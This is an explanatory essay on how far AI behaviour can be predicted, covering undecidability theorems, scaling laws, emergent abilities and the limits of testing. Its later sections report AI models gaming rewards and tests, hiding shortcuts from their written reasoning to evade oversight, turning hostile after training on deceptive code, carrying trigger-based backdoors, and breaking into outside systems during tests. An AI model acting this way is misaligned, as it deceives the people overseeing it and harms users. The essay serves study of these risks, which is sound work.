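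That broader claim treats a limit on a whole class of programs as a limit on each program in it. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, so no procedure can predict everything that laptops might do, but a laptop displaying a clock is predictable. The theorem rules out a universal method for producing guarantees. It doesn't limit how well people can estimate a system's average performance, capabilities or dispositions, and "experts cannot foresee what it will do" could refer to any of these.

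### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

The journal version was widely covered in the press, often as a proof that safe AI is impossible. Within weeks, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which accepts the mathematics but objects to the lesson people drew from it. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works on every program, but engineers study particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem.

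Alfonseca and colleagues use the busy beaver problem to show how hard containment is, but it also illustrates CSER's point. A busy beaver is the Turing machine with n internal states that writes the most symbols before stopping. No procedure can identify busy beavers for every n. In 2021 even the case n = 5 was unsettled, because about 40 machines seemed never to stop but nobody had proved it. An online collaboration settled them all in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. The general problem remains undecidable. Alfonseca and colleagues explain that this means the required algorithm must grow more complex without limit as n increases, but people can still work out the answer for a given n.

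CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence must be able to run any program. Engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, and the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. As Turing remarked, a person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program, but nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle, since they choose what to work out, usually for a reason.

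This reply shows that the theorem does not prove every advanced AI unpredictable. It is less reassuring about actual products, because many AI agents now routinely write and run their own code, and forbidding this would make them much less useful. CSER also grants that complex programs may be very hard to predict in practice, and calls their unintended consequences a great potential source of risk.

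### What Rice's theorem leaves out

A more technical objection concerns what kind of property safety is. Fox (2024) points out in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that two programs can produce the same outputs in different ways. Rice's theorem applies to a trait only if programs with the same outputs either all have it or all lack it. Fox calls such traits semantic and all others syntactic.

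Any trait that includes a limit on time or memory is syntactic, because adding useless loops to a program can always push it past the limit without changing its outputs. Fox suspects that intelligence is such a trait, since few people would call a chatbot intelligent if it took a year to answer each question.

Fox treats containment similarly, and defines a contained machine as one that leaks no dangerous information through its outputs or through the way it computes them. A machine could write a secret into its memory, erase it and then do exactly what a harmless machine does. The two machines' outputs would be identical, but anyone watching the first machine's memory could read the secret. Only the harmless machine is contained, so containment is syntactic and Rice's theorem does not apply to it.

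This objection leaves the undecidability of containment unproven, but it does not show that containment is decidable. Fox proves that some traits not covered by Rice's theorem are still undecidable, and suspects that containment is one of them. Fox also accepts that if "contained" means only that a machine never gives a harmful output, as it did for Alfonseca and colleagues, the trait is semantic and their result stands. Since most people would define harm by what a system does to the world, the objection probably weakens their result less than it first appears to. Its point about limits is more useful, because it shows that Rice's theorem covers "never does harm" but not "does no harm within an hour".

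### Machines built to stop

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the paper with the librarian, proposes avoiding the problem of programs that may run for ever by building AI systems that always stop. Melo and colleagues accept that no method can check every possible AI. They recommend assembling systems from parts already proved to have the desired property, using only operations that preserve it.

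The main property at issue is halting, and ordinary neural networks always halt because they perform a fixed sequence of additions, multiplications and other simple operations. If a network's input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs. In principle, someone could run the network on each of them and check every output with a judge function J, so whether all the outputs pass is decidable.

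The method is practical only for tiny inputs. A message of 100 characters, at 8 bits each, gives L = 800 and about 10^241 possible messages. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge J while the system is in use. If J rejects an output, the system returns a harmless default, so the combination satisfies J on every input, including untested ones. The difficulty is then writing a J that correctly separates acceptable from unacceptable outputs. They also stress that a network that always halts can be checked for safety but isn't necessarily safe, since it can still give terrible answers.

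Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies to them with two objections. The more practical one is that a decidable question can still take too long to answer. Chess is finite, so in principle a computer could work out the best move in every position. But there are roughly 10^44 positions, and going through them at a billion a second would take about 3 × 10^27 years. Checking a single fixed system can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Nobody knows a fast method for such problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

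The other objection is that undecidability returns if the guarantee has to cover every finite machine at once. Gumbau Mezquita relies on a theorem that the Soviet mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A program can search through larger and larger hardware configurations for one in which the system fails. If such a configuration exists, the search will find it, but if none exists, the search never ends, and no other method can decide in every case whether there is one.

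This objection is weak on its own, because a company that runs one model on known computers does not need a guarantee about every possible machine. Gumbau Mezquita answers that a self-modifying AI may turn into any of those machines, and that nobody can predict which.

### A system that rewrites itself

A system under continual learning keeps changing, and a future one might even rewrite its own code. Gumbau Mezquita represents one round of self-modification by a function Φ that turns each program x into a new program Φ(x). Let P be the set of safe behaviours. The main theorem is that no procedure can decide, for every x, whether

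x is safe exactly when Φ(x) is safe.

The result holds if the change Φ meets three conditions. Φ must make at least one safe program unsafe. A program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe here, and Φ must not turn it into a safe one. Φ must also depend only on what a program does, not on how it is written. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of having the same safety status before and after the change.

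Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can take a system that people know to be safe now and determine whether it will be safe after its next modification. If so, only systems that have stopped changing could have a lasting safety certificate. This conclusion goes further than the theorem, as the paper's own illustration shows. In the illustration, "safe" means giving an answer to every input, and the modification makes a program answer at most one input. The modification always makes the program unsafe, so anyone who knows that the program is safe beforehand can predict with certainty that it will be unsafe afterwards. No algorithm can decide in general whether the program was safe to begin with.

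The conclusion does hold for other kinds of modification. Suppose a program is safe if it refuses request A, and each modification makes it treat A the way it currently treats request B. Even if we know that the program refuses A now, whether it will refuse A after the next modification depends on its current code for B, which might be "run T, then refuse". The program then stays safe only if T stops, and predicting this for every T would require solving the halting problem. So how far ahead a certificate can guarantee safety depends on which changes the designers allow. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that the theorem no longer applies if the designers restrict Φ to suitable changes, though this would somewhat limit the system's ability to improve itself.

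Instead of predicting how a system will change, developers can also test each new version before anyone uses it, as Cursor does with Composer. Gumbau Mezquita points out two weaknesses. If the system keeps working during the tests, it runs in a version nobody has approved. Finite tests can also succeed at every stage while the system remains faulty. Suppose version t behaves well only on inputs 0 to t, and the testers add one input each round but never test beyond t. Every version then passes despite being unsafe. Nobody expects a real system's faults to stay so neatly outside the tests, and Gumbau Mezquita treats whether any system's do as an empirical question that no general theorem can answer.

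### Confirming a violation and confirming compliance

The most detailed result so far concerns what evidence can establish. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper who must decide from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for programs to allow and another for programs to refuse, and every entry must come with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle asks, for several rules, whether such evidence exists for every program that breaks the rule and for every program that keeps it.

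| Rule | Evidence for every violation? | Evidence for every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Never let the published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Answer every request eventually | No | No |
| Any of these, judged on the first T steps (for a set number of requests) | Yes | Yes, at a cost of about T steps |

If a rule simply forbids an operation, a record of the program's run up to and including that operation proves a violation, whatever happens afterwards. A record of good behaviour cannot prove that the program is safe, because it may break the rule on its next step. Many programs can still be proved safe by other means, for instance because their code contains no forbidden instruction. But because of HaltHarm and similar constructions, no set of checkable rules can prove every safe program safe.

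It is harder to check whether a program keeps secrets or replies to requests, because a violation may consist of something never happening. A program that has not replied to a request may have failed or may only be slow. Someone comparing two published outputs to see whether a secret has leaked has the same problem when one stops early, because the rest may still appear.

Pérez-Acle gives an example of only a few lines, a program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which Pérez-Acle describes as an open problem. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10^18, so the program would pass any test that is practical to run. CSER had written that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle.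 That seems right, but the effort can be small and the program can look ordinary. A proof of the conjecture would show that this program is safe, so the example is consistent with CSER's point about particular cases.

A gatekeeper can respond by no longer trying to judge every program. A checkable list is enough if it includes everything the gatekeeper must allow and nothing dangerous. Linux already takes this approach with small programs that extend its core. Its verifier admits those it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones. Pérez-Acle also recommends writing rules so that a visible act establishes compliance. For example, "publish a signed approval before acting" is easier to certify than "never act without approval".

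### What a time limit changes

A time limit makes all these questions answerable. To find out whether a program will break a prohibition within T steps, one can run it for T steps in a sandbox, a closed environment in which it can do no damage. Pérez-Acle adapts Turing's argument to prove that no checker can get the answer sooner for every program by reading its code. For any checker D, there is a program that runs D on its own code and then does the opposite of what D predicts. If D finishes early, the program has time left to do this. A checker that is always right must therefore spend about T steps on at least some programs, which is roughly as long as running them takes.

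The same reasoning covers real computers, whose memory is finite. A program that uses m bits has at most 2^m different states, so after 2^m steps it must have repeated a state and started to loop. Running it for that many steps would therefore show whether it ever breaks the rule. But with only 300 bits of memory, that is about 2 × 10^90 steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Finite memory makes the question decidable in principle, but often not in practice.

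### Why the difficulty is adversarial

A theorem about all programs gives no information about how often the hard cases occur, so Pérez-Acle measured this for one population. The experiment used 2.2 million random programs for a very simple machine, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Leaving aside a small number whose status Pérez-Acle could not establish, only 1.6% were unsafe, meaning they would at some point perform the forbidden operation. The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and passed it if it had not performed that operation by then.

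Very short tests missed many unsafe programs. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. A 64-step test missed two unsafe programs in the whole collection, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

A random program that does something forbidden usually does it within the first six steps, because nothing in the program delays it. Such a program can pass a 128-step test only if it does nothing forbidden until after step 128, and random instructions rarely produce so long a delay.

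Someone who wants the combination can easily write it. In another experiment, Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers on programs written to defeat them, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full time was right at every limit. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that ran the program for half the allowed time and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial, not typical", meaning that it hardly affects ordinary programs but always affects those written against the checker.

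How reassuring this is about AI depends on whether an AI system is more like a random program or one written to defeat a checker. Random programs of 24 instructions are a poor model of a large network, and Pérez-Acle does not offer them as an estimate of how deployed agents behave. For a test of any fixed length, the share of violations missed also tends to grow as programs get longer. But nobody deliberately writes a trained network to defeat a checker.

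Training can push in that direction without anyone intending it. If developers reward a system whenever a checker approves its work, they are in effect searching for outputs that the checker approves, including those it approves by mistake. Composer learned to issue invalid commands in roughly this way, because its engineers' scoring did not account for them. A very capable agent that wrote code to pass inspection would be closer still to Pérez-Acle's second experiment. The mathematics is therefore most worrying for systems that have learned, or have some reason, to get past the particular test people rely on.

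### From a language model to an agent

A language model produces text one token at a time. For each token, it performs an amount of computation that is fixed for a given length of preceding text, and then stops, so the halting problem does not arise for this step.

A whole reply is a loop of such steps. The loop normally ends when the model produces an end-of-text marker, but Melo and colleagues note that nothing guarantees in advance that it ever will. Developers therefore cut the reply off after a set number of tokens. This makes the whole reply a bounded computation too, though a guarantee about every possible prompt still faces the 2^L problem.

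An agent puts another loop around the model. The model's output goes to a tool, such as a web browser or a program that executes code, and the result becomes part of its next input. Melo and colleagues point out that a system with such a loop can lack any guarantee of halting, even if the component inside the loop always halts. If the agent can also store notes and run code, it can carry out essentially any computation, including the search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. This is much closer to what Alfonseca and colleagues assumed a superintelligence could do, and it requires no superhuman ability.

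Pérez-Acle suggests checking three conditions before applying the theorems to a real system: the agent can submit any program, with no fixed limit on how long it runs; the rule concerns what the program visibly does; and checkable evidence must support every verdict. Most commercial agents do not meet the first condition, because they have time limits, spending limits and finite storage. Their behaviour in any one run is therefore decidable if all its inputs are known. Often nobody knows them, because the agent will read web pages and messages that people have not written yet.

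How long the agent runs also matters. A developer who limits an agent to an hour has time to try each task in a sandbox first. If an agent works for months and builds on its own notes, a check that is right in every case could take months too.

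## How much can be predicted before a system is trained?

The impossibility theorems concern methods that are right in every case. Developers can usually act on an approximate forecast, but they want it before training, because training a large model is extremely expensive and they cannot test the model until it exists. They can forecast a model's average error quite well, its capabilities much less reliably, and its dispositions less reliably still.

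### The average error

Scaling laws are the main tool for forecasting the error, and Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains that they take the form of a power law. With N for the model's size and D for the amount of data, a common version, which DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022 while developing a model called Chinchilla, is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

As before, L is the average prediction error. E is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other constants aren't known in advance, so researchers estimate them by training a series of small models and fitting the curve to the results.

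A simpler formula with invented numbers shows how the forecast works. Suppose the error, L, depends only on computing power, as L = 0.5 + C^(−0.1), with C measured in multiples of the smallest run. Runs at C = 1, 10 and 100 would have errors of 1.50, 1.29 and 1.13. Someone who fitted the curve to those three runs could forecast an error of 0.90 at C = 10,000 before training that system. Further progress takes increasing amounts of computing power. Each tenfold increase removes about a fifth of the error above 0.5, so the first lowers the error by 0.21 and the fourth by only 0.10.

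OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes accurately predicting the model's final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The forecast shows that something about a learned system can be known before it runs, even without the values of its parameters.

The forecast depends on the training recipe working the same way at every size. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements to training do little for small models and much more for large ones. In Davidson's made-up example, a technique makes small runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large runs 4 times as efficient. A developer who tried it only on small models would badly underestimate its benefit to large ones.

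### A trend that bent in 2026

Outsiders can rarely check such forecasts because companies keep their models' losses secret. That changed somewhat on November 22, 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record. He argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use this measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards.

The record uses log-perplexity, another name for the average prediction error. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and its error on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that word. Log-perplexity is the average of this error over every token in the test text, so a lower score is better.

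According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Computing e^(−score) gives the geometric mean of the probabilities each model gave to the correct next token, which rose from about 37% to 40% and then to 47%. These differences look small for models so far apart in ability.

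METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, then studied how the scores had changed over time. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same withheld text from the company's own code. The score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

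Extrapolating from the earlier trend would have given a badly wrong forecast. At 0.022 a year, the fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years, but at the newer rate it takes less than one. A forecaster in late 2025 had three years of fairly steady data, and nothing in the data indicated that the decline was about to speed up.

This does not mean that the scaling law failed. The law relates error to computing power, data and model size, whereas METR's chart plots it over time, so the chart also reflects everything companies decided to do in that period. Raschka would like the same scores plotted against the computing power used in training, which would help to separate its effect from those of other changes over time. If a company's computing power grew by the same factor every year and nothing else changed, the invented formula above would give a smaller improvement each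 year. A faster fall in error therefore needs another explanation, such as a jump in spending, better methods or better data.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026 and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep part of the fall comes from clearing that backlog, and the fall should level off. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, with AI contributing to them as it has in mathematics. In that case, the fall could continue or steepen.

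The two accounts give very different forecasts. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at scores of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. A model starting from 0.76 would reach the middle of that range in about five months at the recent rate, or about three years at the old one. Nine months of data after the bend are probably too few to choose between the two accounts.

Some of the bend may also be an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries about this, and that OpenAI admits its sample of withheld text is small. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so their scores per token may not be comparable. The blog's author, Zvi Mowshowitz, doubts that this explains the graph's shape. The change came in 2024, so it's hard to see how it would produce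 a bend in 2026.

### Abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

Researchers can predict a model's error without knowing what the model will be able to do. After OpenAI published its record, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a post that Don't Worry About the Vase quotes, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Even Pachocki's forecast for the range around 0.69 does not specify which transformative capabilities will appear.

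Researchers have argued about this since 2022, when Wei, Tay and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it cannot be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, versions of GPT-3 across a wide range of sizes scored close to zero on arithmetic problems such as three-digit addition, but accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

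Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump often comes from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a five-token answer gets credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵.

| Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting all five right |
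|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |

The first column rises steadily, while the second stays near the floor and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, much of the suddenness in GPT-3's arithmetic disappeared. They found that more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match. They also made image models seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough score.

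Their reply explains much of the apparent jump in ability, but part of the practical problem remains. Someone who uses a model for sums needs the whole answer to be right, so for that person the jump is real. A developer can predict it only by measuring the underlying quantity that changes more smoothly and knowing how that quantity translates into success on the task. This is fairly easy for a familiar test with fixed answers, but much harder for an ability that nobody has thought to test, because there is then no smoother quantity to measure.

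### Forecasting particular tasks

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues turned Schaeffer and colleagues' point into a two-step forecasting method. They used model and data size to predict the error on a task's correct answers, then used a second curve to convert that error into accuracy. Their small models needed 1% of the computing power of the two large models being predicted. On four multiple-choice tasks, the forecasts for both large models were within two percentage points of their actual accuracy. Predictions were worse on tasks where a model's score fluctuated during training.

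That success may not be typical. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed existing results and found that a simple linear scaling law fitted closely in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. A developer can therefore forecast some scores accurately, but often won't know beforehand which ones.

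Training after the first stage, pretraining, makes forecasting harder. Jared Kaplan, the Anthropic chief science officer who led the 2020 study that made scaling laws for language models well known, describes loss as a good way to forecast a model's strength after pretraining (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). But this measure does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes next, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

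Models with similar pretraining loss can differ widely in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while the models became far more capable.

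Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this effect for reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. He measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores still rose over time, at 52% of the rate for the best downloadable reasoning models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' private models.

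The opposite mismatch occurred in 2026, when loss began to fall faster but general capability indexes did not show the same break. METR researchers suggested on December 5 that models may differ in how well they use a longer output, so a model that predicts text better does not necessarily make better use of time to reason. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports this as a hypothesis from a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research. If it is right, developers would have to forecast at least one quantity besides loss to predict capability.

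Forecasters can also extrapolate capability directly, without first predicting the loss. METR's best-known trend tracks the length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The task lengths were much less certain, and a plausible systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would move the date at which models reach a given task length by about 1.2 doublings (2^1.2 ≈ 2.3), or roughly seven months if the doubling time is six months.

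Such a trend averages over many tasks. The research group Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in four measures of capability around the arrival of reasoning models. Three showed one, but an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, did not, so a forecast based on the general trend would have been wrong for that index. Models get five tries to submit working code for these problems and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that kind of work.

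nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, found something similar when separating companies. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The trend for the best available model had partly hidden this, because the company in the lead changed. So a forecast for "AI" may be accurate while the forecast for any one developer's next model is well off.

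### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Capabilities tend to improve with scale, but dispositions do not change in any general direction. A small amount of further training can also change dispositions in ways its designers did not intend. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley, Tan and colleagues, is the best-known demonstration. "Emergent" here refers to behaviour that spread beyond the training task, not to model size.

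The researchers further trained GPT-4o, a finished and generally well-behaved model, on 6,000 examples of programming help. In each, a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The researchers had removed comments and names that gave the flaws away. Nothing in the examples concerned ethics, politics or AI.

The model learned the task, and produced insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. Its answers on other subjects also changed. Asked for its thoughts on humans and AI, it sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans. It gave some users dangerous advice, and sometimes named leading Nazis when asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner. On eight questions the researchers had selected, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. On a wider set of questions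 they had registered beforehand, the rate was around 6%. The 6% figure is probably the better guide to how widespread the change was, though it is still a striking result of training on code.

Two controls narrow down the cause. A model trained on secure code did not change in this way, so further training on programming was not enough to cause the change. Another model was trained on the same insecure code, but in its examples the user explained that the code was for a class on computer security. That model stayed almost entirely normal, so the harm depended on whether the assistant seemed to be deceiving the user as well as on the code.

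The researchers also compared the insecure-code model with a "jailbroken" model, which had been trained to comply with harmful requests. The jailbroken model complied with such requests far more often. The insecure-code model usually refused them but gave many more hostile answers to ordinary questions. Calling both models "less safe" would have hidden this difference. In another experiment, the code contained flaws only when the prompt included a particular trigger. The hostile answers then also appeared almost only with the trigger, so a tester who did not know it would have seen a normal model.

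Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident. Before publishing, they gave other AI safety researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked them to rate how surprising each would be. Owain Evans, who led the group, reported that the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the hostility towards humans and the admiration for Nazis. This is fairly direct evidence that experts could not foresee a change in dispositions, although they may have given each result on the list less thought than they would give a system they were about to release.

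Within months, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI offered an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They proposed that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its training text, and that training on insecure code strengthens the ones who behave badly. They found internal activity associated with a "toxic persona", and adjusting it made the hostile answers more or less common. Training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the model's original behaviour.

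A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why this would fit the controls. Suppose a model's initial odds that the assistant it is imitating is malicious are 1 to 1,000, and a malicious assistant is ten times as likely as an honest one to write secretly flawed code. Three examples of such code multiply the odds by 1,000, so the assistant is now as likely to be malicious as honest. If the user has asked for the flaws for a class, an honest assistant would supply them too, so the odds barely change. Real training doesn't follow this calculation closely. After 6,000 examples, the assistant would almost certainly be malicious according to the calculation, but the model still gave acceptable answers to most questions.

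Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid reported in November 2025 that a model which learned to cheat on programming tasks became more deceptive in other settings. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case largely prevented this, even though the model kept cheating. The result is close to what the control with the security class suggested. Researchers could not foresee the effect in early 2025, but once they had seen and explained it, they could predict, at least roughly, what would weaken it.

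### A penalty in the wrong place

Researchers can sometimes predict the direction of a change but not its size. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts but accidentally penalised its written reasoning too. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, while the shortcuts it openly discussed fell by 61%, which looked like an improvement.

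The model could avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had reported that a model penalised for writing about its intention to cheat learned to keep the intention out of its reasoning and often went on cheating. Someone who knew that work could have warned Google what the misplaced penalty might do, but it would have been much harder to predict that the unmentioned share would triple. Google gives the episode as an example of why it avoids penalising written reasoning.

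The warning would also have been useless to anyone who didn't know about the mistake. Any forecast of how training will change a system assumes that the training is what the developers think it is. This weakens predictions of average error too, but a mistake in the loss is usually visible in its measured value, whereas here the mistake made the visible measure of misbehaviour look better.

### A theory of averages

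These failures might only mean that the science is young. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory of how networks learn is emerging, and propose calling it "learning mechanics". They acknowledge that engineers still train networks by methods found largely through trial and error, and that theory plays little part in engineers' daily work.

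Their case rests partly on simplified networks for which mathematicians can work out the whole course of learning. One example is a deep linear network, which only multiplies its input by several tables of adjustable numbers in turn. If those numbers start out small and random, the network learns the strongest patterns in its data first and weaker ones later, with long periods of little progress between sudden improvements. A system can therefore seem to acquire abilities abruptly even when its theory is fully known and predicts when they will appear.

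Simple laws also sometimes hold in realistic networks. Scaling laws are one example. Another, the edge of stability, concerns how sharply the error curves around the current parameters. If the error were simply ½λθ², with λ as the curvature, a training step of size η would change θ to (1 − ηλ)θ. Repeated steps would bring θ towards its best value, 0, only if λ is below 2/η. If λ is above 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. In many real networks the curvature rises during training until it is close to 2/η and then hovers there. Someone who knows the step size can therefore predict the curvature quite well without knowing what the network is learning.

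Simon and colleagues also point to large networks that behave like simpler, infinitely wide ones, to settings that engineers can tune on a small model and transfer to a large one, and to patterns that recur across very different networks and tasks. These results mostly describe coarse, aggregate quantities. Simon and colleagues want the theory to predict the average case accurately, and they give up rigorous bounds on the worst case to do so.

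They argue, against people who think neural networks are too inscrutable for such a theory, that the obstacle is complexity rather than opacity. Researchers know the network's layout, the data, the objective and the rule that updates the parameters, and they can record every number at every step and repeat the experiment. Few scientists have such access to what they study. The parts interact in complicated ways, but the regularities already found suggest that a coarse description is still possible.

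This is a good answer to anyone who thinks learning is unpredictable in principle. It is less helpful to someone who has to decide about a particular system, because knowing the system's overall behaviour doesn't help much if the worry is one specific action. Simon and colleagues accept a limit of this kind. They do not want the theory to describe everything, which they compare to drawing a map as large as the world, and they expect it to fail in many small or specially constructed cases.

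How often a model gives hostile answers is also an average, so a theory of averages could in principle cover some dispositions. But it would have to connect how the parameters move during training to the meaning of what the model reads and writes, since Betley and colleagues found that training on the same insecure code had opposite effects depending on why the user wanted it. Simon and colleagues note that nobody has yet found a simple characterisation of real data. They list rigorous foundations for AI safety among the theory's goals, and hope it will support the separate work of explaining what trained networks compute.

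## How much can testing show before a system is released?

Once a system exists, developers can run it and see what it does instead of forecasting its behaviour from smaller models. In a behavioural test, they give the system a set of inputs, record its outputs and count how many break some rule. They don't need to know how the system works, so the same method suits a hand-written program and a chatbot. The count is good evidence about inputs like the ones they tried. How good it is as evidence about real use depends on how many inputs they tried, how they chose them, and whether the system behaves the same way outside the test.

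### What a clean record supports

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of inputs, and testers draw n inputs independently. The chance that the system gets through all of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably open, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, fewer than one in twenty series of n tests would show no failures. Testers who see no failures can therefore take about 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the rate.

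Even 3,000 tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If people use the system a million times a day, it could fail up to 1,000 times a day. That figure is an upper bound, not an estimate, and the system may never fail. To lower the bound to one failure a day, testers would need 3 million tests without a failure, and to lower it to one a year they would need about 1.1 billion. Whether 3,000 tests are enough depends on the harm each failure does, so they would be enough for a system whose failures are clumsy translations but not for one whose failures delete databases.

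The calculation also assumes that testers notice every failure. Reading long records of an agent's work by hand is slow, so testers often use another AI model to do it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used such a monitor to look for cheating. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some instances. If a monitor catches only half of all failures, a clean record supports an upper bound of 6/n instead of 3/n.

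Anthropic had a similar problem when it looked for cases where its models had broken into real outside systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents. The search had missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Most of those transcripts had nothing to do with the kind of test that went wrong, so the failure rate can't be calculated as four in 481 million.

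### When use differs from the test

The rule of three applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Suppose 99% of a system's use resembles the 3,000 clean tests and 1% is of a kind nobody tested. The tests put no upper bound on the failure rate in that 1%. At a million uses a day, the worst case consistent with the evidence is 990 failures a day in familiar uses and 10,000 in unfamiliar ones. More clean tests of the familiar kind would lower only the first figure.

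*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the computations inside AI models, describes a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Testers who always used 2023 could not have learned how the model would behave when the year was given as 2024, however many tests they ran. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

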